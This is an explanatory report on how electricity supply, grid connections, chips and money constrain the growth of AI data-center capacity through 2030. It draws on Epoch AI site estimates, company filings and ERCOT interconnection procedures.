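# How electric power limits the growth of AI computing capacity through 2030

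## What does a megawatt of AI capacity mean?

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses the servers on which companies train and run AI models. The servers and the equipment that cools them need a lot of electricity. A company that rents out AI computing can sell only as much as it has electricity to run, so cloud companies and AI developers state their size in megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). At the end of 2025, the world's AI data centers had roughly 30 GW of capacity, according to *AI energy use*, a collection of analyses by the research group Epoch AI.

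Analysts disagree about whether electricity, chips or money limits further growth. Some of the confusion comes from the unit, because a company that announces a gigawatt may mean anything from an agreement for an empty site to servers already running for a paying customer.

### Power, energy and the choice of unit

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a machine uses energy. A 100 MW data center running at full power uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) of energy in an hour and 2,400 MWh in a day. A site that drew a full gigawatt all year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 8.76 million MWh. Power determines how large the cables and transformers must be, and energy determines the electricity bill.

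Figures in terawatt-hours and gigawatts need converting to a common unit before they can be compared. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI data centers connect to power systems, reports that data centers of all kinds used 416 TWh in 2024, an average draw of about 47 GW. The 30 GW of AI capacity is the most that AI sites could draw at once, not their average draw, so dividing it by 47 GW does not give AI's share of consumption.

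The same caution applies to comparisons with cities. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW for its computing hardware. San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The New Carlisle figure is the most its hardware can draw, and a data center need not always run at full capacity. Comparisons with homes are even less precise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) equates 1 GW with around a million US homes, while The Next Web's *Nebius revenue grew 454%* equates slightly more than 1 GW with 750,000.

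Megawatts are a better measure of computing capacity than chip counts, although chips differ greatly in how much computing they do with the same electricity. The cloud company CoreWeave (2026) reported that, on one customer's workloads, racks of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips produced 4.8 times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) as racks of the earlier GB200 generation. Both racks hold 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, so counting GPUs would miss this difference.

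Researchers compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a GPU from 2022. Epoch AI estimated that about 15 million H100-equivalents had been delivered worldwide by late 2025. The conversion requires knowing which chips a site holds, but developers have to secure power for a site years before choosing its chips. The building and its substation also outlast several generations of servers. Epoch AI finds that AI hardware gets about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so the same megawatts support more computing as servers are replaced.

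Outsiders can also estimate a site's megawatts. Epoch AI often infers them from the chillers and cooling towers visible in satellite images. When it knows the type and number of chips, it uses a more reliable method, multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip. About 80% of the time, its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that means a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW, so its lead over the next two sites, estimated at 946 and 824 MW, could easily be an error.

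### IT power, facility power and PUE

The 1,037 MW at New Carlisle is IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware: GPUs, ordinary processors, memory and networking. Facility power is IT power plus whatever the cooling system uses and whatever escapes as heat in transformers and power converters. The ratio between them is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

$$\text{PUE} = \frac{\text{facility power}}{\text{IT power}}$$

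Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total power divided by the power its IT equipment uses, so a building with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.0. Unless it has better evidence about a particular building, Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else. If a site's grid connection supplies 1,000 MW of facility power, a PUE of 1.2 leaves 833 MW for IT equipment (1,000 ÷ 1.2), and a PUE of 1.4 leaves 714 MW. The 119 MW difference is more than the roughly 100 MW at which Epoch AI starts to track a data center.

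The AI chips get far less than 833 MW. GPUs take about 40% of the power in an AI data center, according to Epoch AI's breakdown, or about 400 MW of the original 1,000 MW.

Epoch AI uses peak PUE, the ratio when the site draws the most power, while operators usually publish a yearly average. The average tends to be lower because chillers use the most power on hot days. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, reports a 2025 average of 1.25, against a global industry average of 1.54 that covers data centers of every kind. The grid connection has to cover the hour of highest demand, so dividing its capacity by average PUE overstates the power available for servers.

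A site can count as a "gigawatt data center" or not depending on whether you measure IT power or facility power. Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that serves OpenAI, had about 824 MW of IT power in November 2026. Multiplying by 1.2 gives a facility power of 989 MW, and multiplying by 1.4 gives 1,154 MW. The cost per gigawatt also depends on the measure. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a typical AI data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Multiplying IT gigawatts by the facility price therefore underestimates the cost by about a third.

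### One site, from land to paying customer

Suppose a developer plans a campus with 300 MW of IT power, in three buildings of 100 MW each. At a PUE of 1.2, the campus needs 360 MW from the grid.

The developer is a company that finds sites, builds on them and often becomes the landlord. It starts with land, preferably near a high-voltage line, and must arrange financing, water and equipment at the same time. Local consent also matters. Song and colleagues cite Detroit, where in 2026 the city council passed a resolution against unrestricted water use by data centers and a nearby utility authority cut off water to one data center for 12 months.

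Next the developer seeks a power agreement with the utility, the company that owns the local lines and sells electricity through them. This agreement sets how many megawatts the site may draw and from when. In a power purchase agreement, by contrast, a buyer commits to buy the output of a power plant. Because a purchase agreement covers only energy, a campus can have agreements for all the electricity it will use and still lack a line large enough to deliver it.

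A grid operator runs a region's high-voltage network and keeps supply and demand in balance. PJM does this in part of the eastern United States, and ERCOT does it in most of Texas. The operator studies whether the existing lines and substations can carry another 360 MW in the hour of the year when everyone else's demand is highest. If they cannot, somebody has to build more lines or substations. Even if the existing network is sufficient, the campus needs its own substation, where transformers lower the voltage to a level the buildings can use.

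Meanwhile the developer puts up the buildings and installs cooling, switchgear and batteries. Song and colleagues estimate that building a data center takes 18 to 36 months and the grid-side work takes 5 to 10 years, and they describe finished data centers that cannot connect. When the substation is ready, the developer and the grid operator test the connection against the operator's technical rules, and an unexpected result can cause further delay. Then the utility switches on the supply, and the first hall is energized but has no computers yet.

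The tenant usually installs the servers. The landlord in this example leases turnkey space, meaning halls that already have electricity and cooling. Other landlords lease a powered shell, a building with a power supply but an unfinished interior, and the tenant installs the cooling and electrical plant too. The tenant may be a hyperscaler or a neocloud, a younger cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips, such as CoreWeave or Nebius. Even after the servers are installed, the tenant has nothing to sell for a while. A Nebius executive told analysts in August 2026 that the company still has to commission the building, build the network and server clusters, load its software and bring customers on board, which takes a few months, The Next Web reported.

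The final customer is often an AI lab, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that develops the models. It can also be another cloud company. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* lists the hyperscalers as the company's main competitors and says several of them are also its customers. Nebius has sold capacity to both Microsoft and Meta. Some companies fill several of these roles. Amazon develops sites and owns and rents out the servers in them, and in a few places a single firm is both utility and grid operator.

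A neocloud that owns its servers still depends on the companies earlier in the chain. CoreWeave leases the buildings that house its existing data centers, and it warns in its annual report that after an outage it could depend on the landlord, as well as the utility, to restore power.

### Contracted, connected and active

Companies announce megawatts at different points along this path. Contracted power is all the power a company has secured by agreement with a utility or landlord, whether or not any electricity is flowing. All 300 MW of the example campus can count as contracted before construction begins.

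Nebius uses the term "connected power" for a later stage. In Nebius' *NBIS Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), management said that connected power results from building the shell and installing the electrical equipment, cooling equipment and batteries. On an earlier call, transcribed by Fintool (2025), Nebius said that connected power is "either active or ready for GPU deployment". The term therefore covers halls where servers are already running as well as those where none have been installed.

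Active power is the narrowest label, covering only capacity that is energized, fitted with servers and available to customers. CoreWeave's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) links the company's active gigawatt to converting contracted capacity into cloud services that bring in revenue. Active power is the figure to use for the computing a company can sell today.

When the campus's first building is serving customers, the second is energized but empty, and the third is a steel frame, the owner can correctly report 300 MW contracted, 200 MW connected and 100 MW active. Adding these figures gives 600 MW, twice the size of the campus, because every active megawatt is also counted as connected and every connected megawatt is also counted as contracted.

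The gaps at real companies are about this large or larger. At the end of September 2026, CoreWeave had over 4.6 GW contracted and over 1.7 GW active, so nearly two thirds of its contracted power was not yet earning revenue. That quarter it added more than 900 MW of contracts and a little over 200 MW of active power. According to Constellation Research's *Nebius' Q2 revenue boom*, Nebius expected in August 2026 to end the year with 5 GW contracted and 0.8 to 1 GW connected. It expected almost all of the contracted power to come online over the following three to three and a half years.

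Contracted capacity runs so far ahead of built capacity because contracts are cheap. Nebius told investors in 2025 that land and power take around 1% of the capital cost of a data center, the building and its electrical plant 18 to 20%, and the GPUs the remaining 80%. Its policy is therefore to secure as many sites as possible, build as many as its capital allows, and buy GPUs only when demand is signed or clearly visible. Epoch AI's estimate gives hardware a smaller share, $30 billion of the $44 billion per gigawatt, or 68%. One likely reason is that Nebius leases some of its buildings, so landlords pay for part of the construction. Under either estimate, a contracted megawatt commits a company to very little of the eventual spending, so a large contracted total is more a measure of how much a company could build than a forecast of how much it will.

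Totals from different companies also overlap. When Nebius leased space from the developer Vantage Data Centers in Newport, Wales, in August 2026, the same megawatts counted toward both Vantage's campus and Nebius's capacity. A hyperscaler that rents Nebius's servers there could reasonably count the megawatts a third time. Site-by-site counts such as Epoch AI's are therefore a safer basis for a world total than company announcements. Site counts can still mislead, because large campuses open in phases and headlines tend to give the final size. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's ranking, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW of IT power, but not until 2028.

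### What limits new capacity

For a megawatt to become active, an energized hall, the chips to fill it and the money to pay for both have to be there together. The capacity that opens in a given year is therefore set by whichever is scarcest:

$$\text{new active GW} = \min\left(\text{energized GW awaiting servers},\ \text{GW of chips delivered},\ \frac{\text{money}}{\text{cost per GW}}\right)$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose that in one year energized halls have room for 12 GW of IT power, chipmakers deliver enough chips for 9 GW, and companies can raise $350 billion. At $44 billion per gigawatt, that money pays for only about 8 GW, so another substation would add no capacity that year. If companies raised $500 billion instead, they could pay for about 11 GW, but the chip supply would limit them to 9 GW.

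The formula assumes that customers want all the capacity on offer. This was true for Nebius in late 2025, when the company said that it had sold all its available capacity and that the size of its contract with Meta depended only on how much it had left to sell. Management said the company should in theory build as much as it can, but that supply chains, permits and the amount of capital it could deploy held it back. CoreWeave's annual report lists access to power first in its summary of business risks, followed by dependence on a few equipment suppliers, with the need for more capital a little further down.

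The main limit on growth can differ from year to year and from company to company. Grid connections take the longest to arrange, so decisions about them in 2026 mostly affect capacity at the end of the decade, but a company that already has cash and powered data halls can earn revenue from new chips within months of delivery. The dispute over AI's growth to 2030 is about whether power, chips or money will run short first, and for how long.

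## How much AI capacity is running, and how quickly do new sites open?

AI data centers worldwide had roughly 45 GW of facility power in early December 2026, up from about 30 GW at the end of 2025. Both numbers are estimates, and the plausible range for the newer one is 26 to 68 GW. Most companies do not publish how much AI capacity they run, so analysts infer it from chip sales or from satellite images of buildings.

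### Counting chips

The 30 GW figure comes from chip sales. Epoch AI estimated how many AI chips of each type Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold since 2022. It multiplied each count by the chip's thermal design power (TDP), roughly the most electricity the chip can draw for a sustained period, and then multiplied the total by 2.5:

$$\text{facility power} \approx 2.5 \times \sum_{\text{chip types}} (\text{chips sold} \times \text{TDP})$$

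The factor of 2.5 accounts for the other equipment a chip needs, including ordinary processors, networking and cooling, and for electrical losses. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026), an article about a Stanford report, attributes 11.8 GW of a 29.6 GW total to the chips. The article describes the 29.6 GW as power that AI data centers were using, but it is the most they could draw.

The total depends heavily on the multiplier used to convert chip power to facility power. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its guide to estimating individual sites, multiplies chip power by 1.74 to get IT power, then by a PUE of 1.2 or 1.4, for a smaller overall multiplier of 2.1 or 2.4. With those factors, 11.8 GW of chips would need 25 to 29 GW of facility power, so 30 GW is a slightly high estimate from the same sales data.

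Other errors pull in both directions. The database behind the estimate, Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, includes chips that are ready to install but still waiting for a hall with power, and it does not subtract chips that owners have retired. Both choices push the total up. Leaving out smaller chipmakers such as Groq and Cerebras pushes it down a little. Most of the sales estimates have a 90% interval that spans a factor of about two. An earlier projection, in the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), put the likely total for 2025 at about 21 GW. (The ITU is the United Nations agency for telecommunications.)

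Epoch AI gives the total for mid-2026 only as "tens of gigawatts". A November 2026 analysis in its *AI chips* found that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while AI hardware gets about 40% more energy-efficient each year. Together, these trends imply that the power needed grows roughly 1.9-fold a year (2.6 ÷ 1.4). That would take 30 GW to about 56 GW by the end of 2026, including chips not yet installed.

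### Counting sites

Analysts can also start from the buildings. Epoch AI looks for three things that a warehouse lacks: large cooling units on or around the building, a row of backup generators, and a substation. Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, so the size of the cooling plant shows how much power the servers can use. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit, measures its fans, estimates how much heat such a unit can remove, and calculates:

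$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{cooling capacity per unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead is there because the cooling plant also removes heat from power supplies and lights.

Epoch AI estimated that a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, based on its seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. A permit document lists a water flow that converts to almost exactly the same capacity. Where Epoch AI could compare its cooling model with other data, such as a chip count, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the comparison figures. But it tuned the model on the same data, so these comparisons overstate the model's accuracy. Epoch AI's general margin of error, a factor of 1.4 in about 80% of cases, is a safer guide.

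The errors can be much larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated a building's power at 1.5 GW, far too much for its size. Amazon's standard buildings have no visible cooling fans, so for New Carlisle Epoch AI uses regulatory filings, chip data and an October 2025 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that about 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. That number fits the seven buildings then in use, at about 57 MW each.

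The latest count in Epoch AI's *Data centers* is 99 sites, with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Dividing 20.4 GW by 46% gives a world total of 44 GW of facility power, and the interval gives a range of 26 to 68 GW. The first version of the database, in November 2025, held 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's capacity. By September 2026 it held 86 sites and an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

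Epoch AI works out the 46% by comparing the sites it tracks with its own chip-sales database, so the 44 GW does not independently confirm the chip count. The 46% is also a share of computing, not electricity. If the sites Epoch AI doesn't track run older, less efficient chips, the true total is somewhat above 44 GW. AI data centers typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI, which would be 26 to 35 GW worldwide.

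In the *World Energy Outlook 2026* from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, the capacity of large AI sites grows from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years, which means it doubles at least every eight months. The 17 GW falls between Epoch AI's IT and facility totals for its 99 sites, so the two counts roughly agree. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the capacity of "AI factories", its term for data centers designed specifically for AI, more than tripled in 18 months, which means it doubled at least every 11 months or so. World capacity has grown more slowly, from 30 GW to perhaps 45 or 55 GW within a year, because it includes many smaller and older halls, while large sites started from almost nothing in 2024.

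### The largest site

In August 2024 the largest AI data center was a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, with 237 MW of IT power. By early December 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1,246 MW. It belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI.

| Date of record | Site | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 237 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 |
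| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 398 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 |
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 |
| By early December 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,246 |

Epoch AI fitted a trend to the six records up to June 2026 and found that the record grows 2.3-fold a year, doubling about every ten months (90% interval 8 to 13 months). From the first row of the table to the last, the doubling time is closer to 12 months, which is within that interval.

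New Carlisle's October record is weaker evidence than it appears in the table, because the 1,037 MW is in effect a forecast whose date has passed. The latest high-resolution image behind Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates from June 2026, when the two newest buildings had roofs but crews were still installing generators and cooling around them. Epoch AI estimated the October date using a rule of thumb of five months from a finished roof to operation, plus four months for the unfinished work. In September it had already recorded October 19 as the expected date, and its *AI data centers updates*, a log that software generates from the database, shows the increase on exactly that day. Nothing in the log confirms that the two buildings opened.

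The growth of the record may slow. After Colossus 2's next expansion, to 1,531 MW in early 2027, Epoch AI knows of three planned records in 2028: Meta's Hyperion with 1,676 MW, New Carlisle with 1,925 MW and Fairwater in Wisconsin with 2,263 MW. These three are about half as large as the trend predicts, and a line through the planned sites doubles only every 20 months. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown, although it believes it has found most of the record-setting sites through 2028. The database could still be missing some, because it includes only planned sites where construction has started. Colossus 2 went from bare ground to the record in under 16 months, so a site that sets the record in mid-2028 might not break ground until early 2027.

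### From bare ground to a gigawatt

In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of facility power. None of the sites it tracked had reached 1 GW, so the range came largely from projections. The one-year figure was xAI's own target for Colossus 2. Three sites have since reached 1 GW, so their times can be measured.

Colossus 2 took about 15 months. Crews began clearing land next to an existing building in February 2025, and the first 239 MW were running by October, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The company powered the site with gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi. New Carlisle took about 25 months, from February 2024 to March 2026. Stargate Abilene took about 29 months, from May 2024 to November 2026, if Epoch AI's estimate for its last two buildings is right.

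Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt faster than New Carlisle mostly because it began operating sooner after land clearing. Colossus 2 took under eight months from land clearing to its first operating cluster, while New Carlisle took more than 16. From there, Colossus 2 took eight months to reach a gigawatt and New Carlisle took nine. Amazon's buildings at New Carlisle are all about the same size, and the company opened the first seven together and the next nine within nine months.

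Abilene was slower in the later stage, at 13 months, probably because it had to wait for a new substation. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a 200 MW substation from 2022, which the owner expanded in 2024, could supply the first two buildings. The other six needed a new 1 GW substation, which was still unfinished in January 2026 and looked complete only in July. A campus can open its first halls quickly on existing power and then have to wait for the rest.

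Build times also depend on what people count as the start. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) dates the start of construction at New Carlisle to September 2024, seven months after Epoch AI's first sign of land clearing, which would cut the build time from 25 months to 18. The same article calls the campus fully operational in October 2025, when seven of its 30 planned buildings were running. For Abilene, Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* counts 12 months from the first walls going up in September 2024 to the opening of the first two buildings, the fastest build Cleanview had measured. Epoch AI counts from land clearing in May 2024 and thinks only one of the two was fully running after 16 months.

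The start date of Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, depends on which milestone is counted. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the campus began as a conventional data center in 2017 and switched to AI in early 2025. Epoch AI's timeline starts with land clearing in April 2022.

### Five forecasts for 2026

In November 2025, Epoch AI named five sites that would likely pass 1 GW of facility power in 2026 and forecast the month for each. The forecast can now be checked against Epoch's newer records. Those records list IT power, so the table converts them to facility power at a PUE of 1.2 and of 1.4. At those values, 1 GW of facility power equals 833 MW and 714 MW of IT power, respectively.

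| Site | Forecast month for 1 GW | IT power on record (MW) | Facility power at a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 (MW) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | 626 in February; 910 in late March | 751–876; 1,092–1,274 | About two months late |
| Colossus 2 | February | 490 in April; 946 in mid-June | 588–686; 1,135–1,324 | About four months late |
| Microsoft Fayetteville | March (borderline) | 636 since mid-June | 763–890 | Not reached |
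| Meta Prometheus | May | 471 in August; 676 at the end of November | 565–659; 811–946 | Not reached |
| Stargate Abilene | July | 618 in September; 824 in November | 742–865; 989–1,154 | About four months late |

Whether Abilene has reached 1 GW depends on the assumed PUE, and a value of 1.2 leaves it 11 MW short. Epoch AI has six sources on the facility power of each Abilene building, with figures from 139 to 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW. At that figure, the eight buildings total 1,176 MW, and the campus passed 1 GW when the seventh opened.

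The forecast for Fayetteville, Georgia, was wrong more about size than timing. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* now lists 636 MW as the site's full planned capacity, which the site reached in June 2026. Two more buildings are going up at the campus, but Epoch AI does not know whether Microsoft will be the tenant. The forecast for Prometheus was wrong about both size and timing. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, an industry expert told Epoch AI in April 2026 that five data centers and one tent on the campus were not for AI, and Epoch AI stopped counting them. The rest of the campus should pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2027, depending on the PUE.

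Epoch AI expects 80% of its operational dates for sites to be within six months of the actual date, so a delay of two to four months at any one site is within that margin. But all five sites were late, which looks less like chance. If each site were as likely to open early as late, independently of the others, all five would be late only one time in 32.

Counts by different analysts do not match either. *Data Centers 2026*, by Data Center Richness, noted that Epoch AI listed New Carlisle as the first site to reach a gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Epoch AI's forecast for the largest site was close. It expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and its latest estimate is 1.475 million. But the forecast was too optimistic about how soon individual sites would reach their forecast capacity.

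### Why sites open late

A building can look finished from above well before it runs. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a completed roof and first operation, to allow for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. It allows more time if cooling or power equipment is missing. Even so, its April 2026 estimate that four buildings were running at Abilene was too high. Oracle, which owns the chips there, posted on April 22 that 200 MW were operational, which meant only two buildings were running. Epoch AI then moved its estimated start dates for the next two buildings to late May and for the last two from July to November.

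Sites that build their own power plants may have to wait for the plant. At Prometheus, Meta puts servers in weatherproof tents and powers them in groups of six from gas plants next to the campus. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* reports that an infrared drone video from August 31, 2026 showed warm roof vents on four of the six tents in one group. About 69% of the turbine capacity at the plant beside them was running, so power and computing matched closely. Twelve more tents to the north looked complete but had no power. Epoch AI expected six of them to start by the end of November, when a second plant was due. It does not expect the other six to start until July 2028, when a third plant should be ready, so those tents could sit unused for nearly two years.

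Equipment is also slow to arrive. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) includes gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines in a timeline of data center bottlenecks that runs to six years. In a press report quoted in Parekh's newsletter post *AI*, an OpenAI manager said transformers were so hard to get that the company had almost considered assembling its own. According to the same report, the Texas grid operator could supply only eight buildings at Abilene until new transmission lines were built, although Oracle's Larry Ellison had talked of up to 20.

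Contractors also fall behind, and a tenant can do little about it. In November 2025 CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast for the year because a developer building a data center for it was behind schedule. Press reports traced the delay to Denton, Texas, where Core Scientific is the landlord. Epoch AI's record for Denton shows 8 MW in May 2025, 67 MW at the end of December and 262 MW in July 2026. CoreWeave cannot bill for capacity until the landlord hands over the hall, so a construction delay of a few months reduced that year's revenue.

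Local politics can stop a project before any of these problems arise. Lordstown, Ohio, banned future data centers. GlobeSt reports that the planning commission in Wilmington, Ohio, postponed a decision on an Amazon data center because of "unanswered questions". Bans and moratoriums mostly affect projects that have not started, so they have little effect on capacity in the next year or two and more later in the decade. Developers sometimes avoid slow permitting. For example, Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have put its turbines in Mississippi to get faster approval.

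### Stargate and the discount for proposals

Planned AI capacity can far exceed the capacity that is running. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* listed seven American sites for Stargate, a $500 billion project of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. The sites had more than 9 GW of planned facility power, and about 0.3 GW was operating.

| Site | Planned facility power (GW) | Progress in April 2026 | Expected completion |
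|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | 0.3 GW operating | Late 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | First building getting its roof | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Foundations | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | First building framed, roof under way | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Foundations | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Foundations | Late 2028 |
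| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Some land cleared | Unknown |

Oracle said on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene, with 618 MW, and gave no date for the other two. Five of the remaining sites, totaling 8.1 GW, are due for completion in the last quarter of 2028. A delay of a few months, like those of 2026, would push much of that into 2029. Because the five campuses are on the same schedule, they will probably also compete for the same transformers, turbines and electricians. Epoch AI expects the last building at Shackelford County in November 2028, which leaves little slack before the end of the year. It estimated that date by adding six months to the construction deadline in a Texas state filing.

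Some planned capacity moves to another site instead of being canceled. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but then decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site with the same developer, Crusoe. Someone tracking only OpenAI's plans would count a cancellation at Abilene, even though the amount of power planned for the area barely changed.

Most proposals are much less certain than Stargate. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, expects that only about a quarter of the power developers have proposed will be used. One reason is that some developers request power for projects they have no firm plans to build, which GlobeSt calls phantom data centers. Uptime's discount makes sense for those proposals but not for sites under construction. All five sites in Epoch AI's 2025 forecast were under construction at the time, and all five are now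 operating, though Fayetteville is smaller than Epoch AI expected. Based on the 2026 record, a campus under construction will probably open two to four months late, or a year or more late if its finished halls have to wait for a new power plant.

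## Why does connecting a data center to the grid take years?

The campuses that opened a few months late in 2026 were already under construction and had arranged their power supply. A developer who starts now faces a longer wait because transmission lines take longer to build than data centers. A typical data center takes two to three years, while a new transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight, according to *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites an estimate that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of the data center capacity planned worldwide by 2030.

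### From request to switch-on

Suppose the developer of the 300 MW campus described earlier, which needs 360 MW from the grid, wants to build in Texas. ERCOT, the grid operator there, counts any site with a peak demand above 75 MW as a large user, according to its June guide (ERCOT, 2026). Sites of that size need a grid study before they can connect.

The developer starts by requesting a connection from the local transmission company, the utility that owns the high-voltage lines. Until this year, a company could join the queue just by filling out an information form, according to Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy, grid regulators are close* (2026).

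Engineers next run a system study. They add the campus's 360 MW to a computer model of the grid, set the model to the hour of highest demand, and look for lines and transformers that would overload. Firm service is supply that the operator plans to maintain at peak, so the grid must be able to carry the new load in every hour of the year. Wu and colleagues point out that a few congested hours at one place can limit how much a site may draw, even if the lines have room the rest of the time.

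The study lists upgrades and their estimated cost, and the developer decides whether to go on. Almost 40% of the withdrawals from US connection queues between 2020 and 2023 happened at this point, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), an essay that argues for replacing the queues. If the developer continues, engineers work out how to connect the site physically and give a second quote. Once the developer accepts it, the two sides sign an interconnection agreement and the utility starts work.

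Texas regulators' staff proposed a standard version of that agreement in November 2026. A data center would pay the full cost of its connection facilities, plus a minimum bill based on its contracted peak demand, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. A developer that reserved 360 MW and used 100 MW would therefore pay for more than it used.

The construction that follows may be only a substation if nearby lines have spare capacity, but otherwise it can require very large upgrades. Oncor, the transmission company for the Dallas area, proposed a $1.2 billion project to connect new loads south of the city. ERCOT finished its review in March 2026 and recommended a $2.9 billion version, partly because it combined the project with another worth $760 million, according to its *System Planning Monthly Status Update* (2026). ERCOT's board endorsed that version in April. Engineering,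 routing, licensing and construction come after the endorsement.

Finally, ERCOT has to approve a request to energize the site. On August 3, 2026, it stopped approving these requests from data centers and crypto mines of 75 MW or more, and at the end of November there was no public sign that it had resumed. If the last two buildings at Abilene had no approval by August, Epoch AI's estimate that they opened in November is too early.

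ERCOT's first group study of large loads, called Batch Zero, gives a timetable for the steps before construction:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Developers file studies and documents | July 10, 2026 |
| ERCOT sorts the projects | Planned for August 7, 2026; provisional results on September 3 |
| ERCOT tells each project how many megawatts it can have | Spring 2027 |
| Developers post financial security and prove control of their sites | June 2027 |
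| ERCOT publishes the final transmission plan | Fall 2027 |

The 2027 dates are from ERCOT's June schedule and may slip. Even if they hold, the final plan will come more than 14 months after filing. Under a March draft of the rules, ERCOT would allocate megawatts for each year from 2028 to 2032, according to Mondaq's *ERCOT’s Proposed “Batch Zero” Process*. So a project that filed in July 2026 might get its first firm megawatts in 2028 if the existing lines have room. If it needs a new line that takes the usual four to eight years, it will wait until between 2031 and 2035.

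### Power plants wait in a separate queue

The often-quoted median wait of 55 months in 2023, up from less than 20 months in 2005, is for power plants, not data centers. Grid operators keep separate lists for plants that would feed electricity into the grid and large loads that would draw it out. The studies for these requests test whether the lines can carry away a plant's output or deliver enough power to a load.

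Works in Progress reports that plants that signed an interconnection agreement in 2023 had a median wait of 34.2 months between request and signature. This suggests that studies and negotiations took up more than half of the 55-month median, although the two medians describe different groups of plants. The 55-month median also excludes plants that were never built, and developers have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests they have submitted since 2000.

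No comparable national median exists for loads, because utilities and grid operators keep their own lists with their own size thresholds. The best available figures are construction times for sites that need major upgrades, such as the four to eight years for a line or the five to ten years that Song and colleagues give for grid-side work. A data center next to a substation with spare capacity can connect much sooner, as the first two buildings at Abilene did.

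### Wires, power plants and equipment

A campus may not get its 360 MW because the lines to the site are full, because the region has too few power plants to meet peak demand, or because the utility is waiting for transformers. People often call all three a power shortage, but they need different fixes. A new gas plant in Houston doesn't help a campus near Dallas whose only line is full, and a new line to that campus adds no electricity when every plant in the state is already running.

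In the United States, the main problem is limited power line capacity, according to Works in Progress. When xAI's first Memphis data center opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid until the utility upgraded its lines, so the company brought in gas turbines. Full lines also raise everyone's costs, because operators have to run expensive local plants when the lines can't carry more power from cheaper ones. Such inefficiencies cost US grids $11.5 billion in 2023, 45% more than the year before.

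Texas is spending heavily on new lines. At the end of May 2026, ERCOT was reviewing $29 billion of proposed transmission projects, more than a third of it for one project in the Panhandle. Projects worth about another $33 billion were already in engineering, routing, licensing or construction.

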